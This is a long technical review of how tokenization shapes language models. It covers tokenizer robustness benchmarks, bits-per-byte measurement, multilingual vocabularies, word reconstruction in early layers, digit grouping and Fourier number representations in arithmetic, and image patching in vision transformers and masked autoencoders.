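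The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of values that training adjusts. Because "rainy" is split into "rain" and "y", it shares a vector with "rain" from the start, whereas "windy" has its own vector and the model has to learn from context that its meaning is related to that of "wind". Giving "windy" its own token also has an advantage, because one vector can store its meaning directly, while the model has to combine "rain" and "y" to get the meaning of "rainy".

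Byte-pair encoding only regroups the text, since anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into the original letters. But a model can use the spelling of "windy" only if it has learned which letters token 12 stands for. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that token vectors encode spelling, especially in larger models. One possible reason is that a model needs spelling to relate words that share no tokens. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reads "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

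Some tokenizers also discard information from the text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tokenizer of Google's T5 cannot represent curly brackets, which makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages. The tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM replaces decorative characters with plain ones, so the model cannot tell a superscript 2 from an ordinary 2.

### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

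Released models differ in their data and architecture as well as their tokenizers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the tokenizer by comparing them. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 new models, each with a tokenizer from a different existing model. All had the same architecture, with about 1 billion parameters (adjustable values) outside the token vectors, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. They also had the same starting values, including the vectors for any tokens their vocabularies shared.

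The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice items, most of them based on 40 easy questions such as the capital of France. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that real users might, with typing errors, missing accents, the wrong keyboard or decorative Unicode characters. The main measure is the share of a model's accuracy that the alterations remove:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered versions}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}.$$

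The table gives results for seven of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Training text | Accuracy on originals | Average drop | Drop on Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 76% | 17% | 51% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 100 GB | 80% | 22% | 53% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 86% | 22% | 11% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 84% | 22% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 87% | 26% | 59% |
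| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 471 GB | 86% | 26% | 57% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 85% | 27% | 54% |
| Average of all 14 | | | 84% | 24% | 53% |

Noise such as typing errors lowered performance more in the other languages (21%) than in English (15%). A misplaced space shows how this can happen. The Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) into two tokens, but it splits "güns ayısı" into four, none of which matches either of the original two. With the byte tokenizer, only the position of the space changes.

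XGLM shows a small drop on Unicode styling because its tokenizer coarsens the text, removing most of the styling before the question reaches the model. As a result, the model also cannot write styled text.

TokenMonster has the smallest average drop even though its vocabulary comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is because it tends to give a word the same tokens whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. But TokenMonster has the lowest accuracy on the original questions. Multiplying the averages suggests that it gets roughly 63% of the altered questions right, about the same as Tekken (62%) and less than XGLM (67%).

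Most of the other gaps are small. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version three times from different random starting values, the average drop ranged from 24% to 27%. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers had average drops between 22% and 27%, so their exact order means little.

### Equal tokens mean unequal text

The models trained on the same number of tokens but very different amounts of text. ByT5's tokenizer uses one token per byte, so its 100 billion tokens covered about 100 GB. The Gemma-2 tokenizer fits more text into each token, so its model trained on 471 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues chose equal tokens over equal text because equal text would have required different numbers of training steps and left some models undertrained relative to others.

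To check whether the difference in text explained the results, the researchers retrained four models (Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Comma and Qwen-3) on identical text, which came to 170 billion tokens for Comma and 105 billion for Llama-3.2. The average drops were 23% to 25%, close to the 22% to 26% found when the models were trained on equal numbers of tokens. The researchers concluded that robustness depends mainly on the tokenizer.

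The check shows that extra text made little difference to these four models, but it removed Comma's advantage. Comma's drop was four percentage points smaller than that of the other three on equal tokens, but on equal text it was 24%, in line with theirs. The check also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, which were trained on the least text and had the most surprising results.

Much longer training may help more. Google's Gemma 2 models, which use the same tokenizer, had average drops of 17% (2 billion parameters) and 13% (9 billion), compared with 26% for the *TokSuite* version. The models also differ in other ways, so training length may not be the only cause. Unicode styling remained hard, with an average drop of 46% across the 20 released models in the main comparison.

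### What a tokenizer contributes before training

Many studies compare tokenizers by bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) apply this measure to models that have learned nothing and show that it depends on the tokenizer, though researchers often describe it as independent.

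An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, so each token costs $\log_2 V$ bits. If the tokenizer cuts $B$ bytes of text into $N$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V.$$

The weather diary has 63 letters, not counting spaces. With single letters as tokens, an untrained model needs $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits per letter. After six merges, the diary is 17 tokens long with a vocabulary of 13, and the model needs $17 \times 3.70 / 63 = 1.00$ bits per letter. The model is still untrained, but the vocabulary now contains information about which letters tend to occur together.

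A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but each token adds more to the score, so the score usually reaches a minimum at some intermediate vocabulary size. Schaeffer and Koyejo found this minimum at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, they found no minimum up to about a million tokens.

They also prove that no replacement measure can fully solve the problem. They list three properties that a fair measure should have:

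- **Truth wins:** for a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- **Equal predictions tie:** two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- **Untrained models tie:** models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

These conflict when the untrained models for two tokenizers, A and B, make different predictions. Suppose text is drawn at random from the predictions of A's untrained model, so that those predictions are the truth. Another model that uses tokenizer A could make the same predictions as B's untrained model. If the true predictions must score best, A's untrained model scores better than this other model. If equal predictions must score the same, the other model ties with B's untrained model. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's, so the two don't tie.

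Bits per byte correctly measures how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but it does not separate what the model learned from what the vocabulary supplied.

A model with fewer bits per byte is not reliably more capable. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with results on four benchmarks for models trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test (a negative value means that fewer bits went with higher scores). One reason is that bits per byte includes the bits needed to produce an answer in the expected form, which multiple-choice accuracy does not measure. In further tests on 49 models, those bits made up most of the difference between tokenizers.

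Another supposedly neutral measure compares a model's loss with the loss that token frequencies alone would give. An earlier paper had defended the measure by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came almost entirely from mixing large and small models, and that it fell to 0.057 once they removed the differences between model sizes.

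### Sharing a vocabulary between languages

A multilingual tokenizer has to divide a limited vocabulary among languages. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers to see which languages this affects most. The main models had 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of 31 languages.

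In every language, bits per byte varied more with the choice of tokenizer than with the random seed. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 were best in at least one. Scores varied more between tokenizers for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52). A tokenizer that works well for these languages does not have to be worse for the others. When the researchers extended one tokenizer's training text from six languages to all 31, scores improved in 30 languages, and the change in English was smaller than the variation between seeds.

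Meister and colleagues tried to give languages with little text a larger share of the vocabulary by changing the mix of text used to build the tokenizer. When they gave 30 languages equal weight, the average score of the 15 that had previously had the smallest weights worsened in all five comparisons. When they reversed the shares so that the languages with the least text got the most weight, Tamil received the largest share and its score worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte.

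Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text in these languages to learn good vectors for the extra tokens. In the diary, a model that reads "windy" as one token must learn its vector from only four occurrences, while a model that reads "wind" and "y" can also learn from "wind" and "rainy". The main models read their training text two to three times. With enough new text to avoid repetition, Tamil's score worsened by only about half as much, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

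These results mostly rely on bits per byte, so some of the differences could come from the vocabularies rather than what the models learned. For example, a tokenizer built without Korean text probably gives even an untrained model a worse score on Korean. But in 21 of 24 languages, the choice of tokenizer also affected accuracy on a grammar test by more than the variation between seeds. So the tokenizer does seem to affect what the models can do, at least for grammar.

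### How early layers rebuild words

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention copies in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward step does a calculation on that vector alone. If a model recombines the pieces of a word, the result should appear at the word's last token, because the word's other tokens can't receive information from the pieces that follow them.

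In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally one token in Llama-2-7B, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They checked at each of the model's 32 layers whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's usual vector than to any other token's. By layer 15 this was true for more than 80% of the words, and 93% matched in at least one layer. When spelling mistakes caused the splits, 66% matched in at least one layer.

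Words that are always split into several tokens have no single-token vector to compare with. The researchers instead inserted the vector from each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may have no whole-word representation of these words, or the test may be unable to detect it.

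Kaplan and colleagues also traced how the model rebuilds a word from its pieces. In the first two or three layers, the last piece draws heavily on the earlier pieces through attention. Feedforward steps then add a vector for the complete word. To test whether these steps matter, they split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals.

| Country name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Whole | 95% |
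| Split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random feedforward updates removed | 74% |
| Split, with updates matching the country's name removed | 41% |

The last two rows involve the same number of updates, in about 5% of the layers. The larger fall in the last row is good evidence that the model uses the rebuilt word to answer the question. The 7-point gap between the first two rows shows that the rebuilding is imperfect.

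Feucht and colleagues found a related effect in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained simple classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. In the early layers, the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of multi-token words and names, even for the current token, but did not fall in the same way at other positions. The drop is consistent with the model replacing information about the individual tokens with information about the whole word or name, though simple classifiers could also fail because the information has changed form.

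The researchers tried to use this loss to list the units that each model forms. Their method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. About 45% of the sequences it picked out for Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only about 5% for Llama-3-8B. Many of the others were longer phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so the model may have fewer split words to rebuild and may group whole words more often.

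### Reading text with unfamiliar splits

A tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks, using splits the models were not trained on. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93% | 91% |
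| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 62% |

The averages overstate the weakest model's performance, because guessing alone earns some marks on multiple-choice tests. On a set of difficult science questions, splitting the text into characters reduced OLMo-2's accuracy from 77% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen-2.5 fell only from 86% to 84% on the same questions. Models of similar size therefore differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar splits.

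All three models had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. Models without it wrote nonsense when given text split into single characters, with words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". But they could still recognise the words. Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 91% of oddly split words without instruction tuning and 92% with it. Neither version could reliably tell an odd split from a real spelling mistake (48% and 56% correct, where guessing would give 50%). The likely explanation is that both versions treat the text as misspelled, and the untuned one continues in the same style.

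Unfamiliar splits can even help. When Zheng and colleagues split Llama-3.1-8B's input into single characters, the model's accuracy rose from 67% to 74% at counting letters and from 69% to 83% at identifying what a piece of code does. (Regrouping digits has a larger effect on arithmetic.) So the model had not fully compensated for the limits of its usual tokens. It can rebuild "northeastern" because all four pieces are in the input, but to find the letters inside a single token it has to rely on what it learned about that token in training.

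### Giving two languages the same token

A vocabulary also determines which pieces of text count as the same token. The word "water" means the same in Dutch and English, but "slim" means "clever" in Dutch. A bilingual model can use one token for "slim" in both languages or a separate token for each, without changing where it splits the text.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained models on pairs of languages and varied how much of the vocabulary the two languages shared. Any overlap led the models to represent related meanings similarly across the two languages, even when the shared tokens had different meanings. The similarity was much weaker when the vocabularies were entirely separate. Models with overlap also did better on tests of inference and question answering across languages, and performance generally improved as overlap increased.

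*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) examines individual words in Dutch and English. Giving each language its own tokens made the two languages' vectors for a word less similar, both for words like "slim", which means "clever" in Dutch, and for words like "water", which means the same in both languages. This helps with "slim", but for "water" the model has to learn the connection that a shared token would have supplied. The results with separate vocabularies suggest that models learn such connections only partly.

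### How far a model can undo its tokenizer

If a tokenizer loses no information, a perfect model could undo the tokenization. Lesci and colleagues prove that adding a word to such a model's vocabulary would not change the probability of that word's letters. They call any change in that probability tokenization bias. The bias is large in an untrained model, where a one-token word in a vocabulary of 32,000 has a probability of 1 in 32,000, and splitting it into two tokens makes it about 32,000 times less likely.

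Measuring the bias in a trained model is harder because each model trains with only one vocabulary, and the words in it are more common than the words left out. Lesci and colleagues addressed this by using the order of the merges. In the diary, "windy" is the sixth merge and "rainy" would be the seventh, so stopping at six makes only "windy" a token even though the two words are almost equally common. In a real vocabulary, thousands of candidates lie on either side of the cutoff. If the probabilities the model assigns to their letters jump at the cutoff, the vocabulary is the likely cause.

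The researchers found such a jump across tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and model sizes. Being a single token made a word's letters up to 17 times as likely in models with under 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as likely in models with 850 million. Both figures are far below the untrained gap, but the bias grew during training.

How a tokenizer splits a word therefore still affects a model that can rebuild the word from its pieces. Such a model can recognise a split word well enough to name a country's capital, yet give that word too low a probability when writing. Better training could in principle remove this bias, but could not restore what a tokenizer like XGLM's deletes. Some newer models have no fixed tokenizer and learn where to divide the text.

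## Splitting numbers into digits

Arithmetic is a cleaner test of how tokens affect what a model learns than ordinary language is. Every sum has one right answer, and people fully understand the structure behind it. A digit's value depends on its place, and a column that adds up to ten or more carries one into the next. Researchers can therefore check whether a model has found this structure and whether its tokens helped or hindered it. This is harder with a word like "northeastern", because nobody can list everything a model should learn about it.

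Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups. Altıntaş and colleagues note that no way of splitting numbers suits every use, since splitting a number into thousands is natural for arithmetic but not for dates.

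### One addition, grouped three ways

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 as an example. Vertical bars mark the token boundaries.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8\|3\|0\|2\|0\|8\|0 | 3\|5\|2\|9\|4\|5\|6 | 1\|1\|8\|3\|1\|5\|3\|6 |
| Threes from the left | 830\|208\|0 | 352\|945\|6 | 118\|315\|36 |
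| Threes from the right | 8\|302\|080 | 3\|529\|456 | 11\|831\|536 |

Grouping digits in threes from the right lets a model add 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 token by token, because 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Grouping from the left does not, because the answer, 11,831,536, has one more digit than the operands, which shifts its token boundaries by one place. Its second token, 315, holds the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds digits. In each operand, the ten-thousands digit is at the end of the first token, and the thousands and hundreds digits are at the start of the second.

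Grouping from the left also makes a digit's position in its token depend on the length of the number. The units digit is a token by itself in 830|208|0 but the third digit of a token in 830|208. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1, points out that a model needs to know the whole number's length to work out this position, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

### Regrouping the digits for a trained model

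Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits from the left. They could send these models only text, not tokens, so they used commas to change the grouping. No token in the vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, so writing 8,302,080 forces the digits to be grouped from the right. Each test had 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, and each problem followed eight solved examples in the same format. With the March 2023 versions, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

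Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well for GPT-3.5 as commas in the same places, so commas probably don't help simply because people often write numbers that way. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more steps of computation. To test whether this explained the benefit, Singh and Strouse added separators that kept the grouping from the left (830,208,0) and, in another test, added extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

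On a larger set of 1,300 problems, with digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the problems whose answer was as long as the longer operand, but 8.25% of those whose answer was longer than both operands. Nearly all the wrong answers to the latter had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

The fourth digit is the first digit of the second answer token, the 3 in 315. A model that adds tokens in matching positions would have trouble with exactly this digit. The sum 830 + 352 = 1182 gives the 118, and 208 + 945 = 1153 gives the 15, but the 3 comes from adding the 2 left over from the first sum to the 1 carried from the second. Singh and Strouse could not look inside GPT-3.5 to confirm that it adds this way. Its output probabilities are consistent with this explanation, since its uncertainty about the second token was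 at least 3.0 bits, close to the 3.3 bits of a random guess among ten digits.

GPT-3.5 had all the information it needed even without commas in the problem. When the solved examples showed it how to repeat each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them. The gap between problems with and without commas was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming the way digits are grouped, and that Turbo is a smaller model.

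Zheng and colleagues later avoided separators by choosing Llama-3.1-8B's input tokens directly. On additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. They also found that models generally write in their usual tokens however the input is split, so Llama probably still grouped its answers from the left. If so, accuracy nearly doubled even though the operands' groups did not line up with the answer's. Misalignment with the answer would then be only part of the problem, and giving the units digit a fixed position may also matter.

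All these tests regroup digits for a model already trained on one grouping, so they cannot show what it would have learned from another. Singh and Strouse describe the "gold experiment" as training the same architecture on the same dataset with numbers split into tokens in different ways.

### Numbers as positions on circles

A model's vectors for number tokens contain parts that repeat at regular intervals, mainly every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Researchers call these parts Fourier features, after the method of describing a pattern as a sum of waves. For a period $T$, the number $n$ has a position on a circle:

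$$c_T(n) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the circle records the last digit. Several circles together can identify the number:

$$\phi(n) = \big(n,\ c_2(n),\ c_5(n),\ c_{10}(n),\ c_{100}(n)\big).$$

The first entry grows steadily while the others cycle, so the numbers lie along a helix. A real model mixes these values and spreads them across the vector.

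To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 27 + 15, the angles are as follows.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
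| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Its last two digits are 42 |

On the circle of period 10, for example, 27 is at (−0.309, −0.951) and 15 is at (−1, 0). The identities give (0.309, 0.951), which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. The circle of period 100 would be enough alone if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 42 into 41 or 43. Neighbours on the circle of period 10 are 36° apart, so a small error is less likely to change the last digit.

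Zhou, Fu and colleagues described this kind of addition, mostly in GPT-2-XL, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). That model's tokenizer uses ordinary byte-pair encoding, which happens to give 819 of the numbers below 1,000 their own tokens. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, which also uses byte-pair encoding. They call the addition of angles the Clock algorithm.

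In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva found separate codes for each digit. They had trouble reading a number's exact value from a model's vectors, but could read each digit accurately with a classifier that detects circular patterns. This worked even for Llama 3 8B, which treats 347 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits are themselves a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on, so the digit code and the helix are closely related.

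Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models also calculate digit by digit. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which have three-digit tokens, they picked out neurons whose activity tracked the units, tens or hundreds. While Llama 3 8B was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. This was intended to change only the last digit, giving 573. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

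In Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into single digits, the same method found a large group for the hundreds, a smaller and briefer one for the tens, and none for the units. Gemma writes the hundreds digit first and can compute the others later, while Llama has to produce all three at once. This could explain the difference, but the models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot establish that the tokenizer caused it.

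### How far unrelated models agree

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. When they ranked the waves in each model's number vectors by strength, all eight had the same top 63. Randomly chosen tokens showed no such agreement. But all eight models have a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the result does not show whether models that read numbers one digit at a time would agree with them.

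Periodic peaks can also appear when a simple classifier cannot read a number's last digit from a model's vectors. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained several networks on the same text with the Llama 3 tokenizer and tested whether a simple classifier could read the last digit from each network's vectors. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer, the standard design for language models, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored near 0 on an LSTM, an older design, although the LSTM had a stronger period-10 signal. Numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues prove that such a classifier needs some periodic signal, but that no amount of signal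 guarantees success.

Trained models pass this stricter test too. In eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the classifier read the last digit almost perfectly. For most of them, it scored near chance on the remainder after division by 7, which decimal notation does not show, but for the largest, DeepSeek-V3, it scored 84. A large enough model can apparently learn properties of numbers that are not visible in their notation.

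*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested Qwen3, which splits numbers mostly into single characters, and Olmo3, which mainly uses three-digit groups. Both models showed similar patterns of behaviour when comparing quantities with units, though they may still encode the numbers differently internally.

### Changing only the number tokens

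When the task stays the same, a model's code for numbers depends on how the digits are grouped, at least in models trained only on addition. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most six-digit numbers a single token. The model with three-digit groups learned circles of period 2, 5 and 10 that a classifier could use. The other model learned neither the peaks at those periods nor a code the classifier could use.

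The reason they give starts from what each answer token requires. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be matching three-digit groups of the operands and $\gamma_i$ the carry (0 or 1). The answer's group is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 and a carry. Remainders suit circles, because both start again after a full turn, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 all fit evenly into 1,000. With one token per number, sums never start again from zero, so nothing pushes the model towards circles.

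Single tokens for six-digit numbers are also much rarer in the training data, which might explain part of the failure but probably not all of it. Models that learned three-digit addition with one token per number were trained on every sum about a thousand times, and their codes still varied with the training method and the random seed. That test changed the task as well as the tokens, so it is weaker evidence than the six-digit comparison.

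The base in which numbers are written also affects the code a model learns. Models that learned addition in base 15 developed usable codes for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while models that learned it in base 16 developed no usable codes. The quantities are the same in every base, so these circular codes reflect how people write numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

Ordinary models use the same tokenizer for the question and the answer. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used a separate tokenizer for each. They trained small models (3.4 million parameters) on three-digit addition and wrote the numbers with the units first, so that no digit of an answer depended on a later one. The table gives results for the five most accurate models of each kind. The last column lists the answer digits that a classifier could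 read inside the model before the model wrote anything.

| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Correct sums | Readable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

What a model computes in advance depends on how the answer is split into tokens. A model that writes 578 as one token has to compute all three digits together, while one that writes the 8 first can compute the 7 and the 5 later. This supports the explanation for the difference between Llama and Gemma.

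Baeumel and colleagues argue that accuracy also depends on the answer's tokens, because models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably across random seeds. But among the best models that wrote whole numbers, reading single digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, so the question's tokens seem to matter too.

How the question splits its numbers matters more clearly when numbers are written in the usual order, hundreds first. The first digit of the answer may then depend on a carry that the model has not yet written. Among models that wrote the answer in single digits, the classifier correctly read the answer's second digit 29% of the time when the question used single digits and 69% when it used whole numbers. Chance is 10%.

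Looking one digit ahead is not always enough. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports that language models fail on such chains of carries because they look only one digit ahead. All the models the researchers studied had this limit, whatever their size or tokenizer.

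Small models seem to be more accurate when numbers are split into single digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained such models from scratch on several number tasks and found that single digits gave higher accuracy than three-digit groups, although they use more tokens. When the task was to average numbers, both did better than methods that encode each number as one token, which have to do the same computation in a single step.

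These experiments come close to the one Singh and Strouse wanted, but they use small models and narrow tasks. The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained on general text share their data and architecture, but their tokenizers differ in much more than how they split digits. Comparisons of released models often ignore digit grouping. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different digit groupings without mentioning the difference. A performance gap between two models in one of these papers may come partly from their tokenizers.

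## Cutting images into patches

Unlike a digit, a single pixel means very little by itself, so builders of vision models usually group pixels before the model processes them. The standard design is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the vision transformer could compete with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small overlapping filters, while taking much less computation to train.

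### From pixels to patch vectors

Cutting an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $p$ gives $N = HW/p^2$ patches. The table shows the arithmetic for a 224 × 224 image, a common size in this research. Each colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue.

| Patch side | Patches | Numbers in each patch |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | 3,072 |
| 16 | 196 | 768 |
| 8 | 784 | 192 |
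| 4 | 3,136 | 48 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 12 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 3 |

Attention compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. An image cut into 196 patches requires about 38,000 comparisons, while one cut into 50,176 requires about 2.5 billion.

Before attention begins, the model turns each patch into a vector. Each entry is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the patch, with the same learned weights used for every patch. The model then adds a position vector that marks where the patch came from. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that from this point on, the model always processes the 256 pixels of a 16 × 16 patch together, while information from outside the patch can enter only through attention.

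The weighted sums mix the pixels reversibly if the vector has enough entries, and coarsen them if it does not. Suppose a grey 2 × 2 patch has brightness 10 and 50 in each row. If the vector's only two entries are the average brightness and the right column's average minus the left's, the vector is (30, 40). A patch with 0 and 60 in the top row and 20 and 40 in the bottom row gives the same vector, so the model cannot distinguish the two patches. A vector with four entries could keep all four brightness values.

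The Base vision transformer uses vectors with 768 entries, as many as there are numbers in a 16 × 16 colour patch, so it can keep all the detail in the patch. The Small and Tiny models use vectors with 384 and 192 entries, so they must drop some detail, but the loss may be slight because neighbouring pixels are often very similar.

Commercial models also reduce the resolution of images to save tokens. According to *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses 32 × 32-pixel patches and allows at most 2,500 on its automatic setting. A 3,072 × 3,072 image would need 9,216 patches, so it is reduced to about 1,600 × 1,600, and an object 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 10. GPT-6.1 can process the same image at full size.

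### Which latent variable a mask picks out

A masked autoencoder learns from unlabelled images by hiding part of each image, encoding the visible part and reconstructing the hidden pixels. The mask divides the image into two variables, and only the information they share can help with the reconstruction. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma et al., 2023) identifies which latent variables make up this shared information.

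They assume that a hierarchy of latent variables generates the image. Each variable depends on its parents, which are the variables directly above it, and on noise of its own. The pixels are at the bottom, and none of them depends directly on another. Every step is invertible, so a variable's value determines the values of its parents and its noise.

For each mask, there is then a unique smallest set of latents $c$ for which

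$$x_{\text{hidden}} = g_1(c, s_1), \qquad x_{\text{visible}} = g_2(c, s_2),$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are invertible and $s_1$, the detail found only in the hidden part, is independent of both $c$ and $s_2$. Kong and colleagues do not use the term, but these conditions make $c$ a natural latent over the hidden and visible parts. Each part reveals $c$ because its function is invertible, and once $c$ is fixed only independent details remain. They also prove that an ideally trained masked autoencoder recovers $c$, up to relabelling, if it meets similar invertibility conditions and has the right number of dimensions.

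The search for $c$ starts at each hidden pixel and climbs the hierarchy until it reaches a variable that also has visible descendants. It collects these variables, then removes any whose path down to the visible pixels passes through another collected variable.

Suppose a dog's breed determines the look of its head and the look of its body, each with some variation of its own. The head generates two patches, the ear and the muzzle, and the body generates two more, the chest and the tail.

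| Hidden | Visible | Latents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | Muzzle, chest, tail | Head |
| Ear, muzzle | Chest, tail | Breed |
| Ear, muzzle, chest | Tail | Body |
| Ear, chest | Muzzle, tail | Head and body |

When the mask hides only the ear, the climb stops at the head, because the head also generated the visible muzzle. When the mask hides the whole head, the climb continues to the breed. When only the tail is visible, the climb from the ear reaches the breed and the climb from the chest reaches the body. The breed affects the tail only through the body, so the procedure deletes the breed and keeps the body. So both very small and very large masks lead to low-level variables. These variables still contain information about the breed, but it is mixed with details of one dog's head or body.

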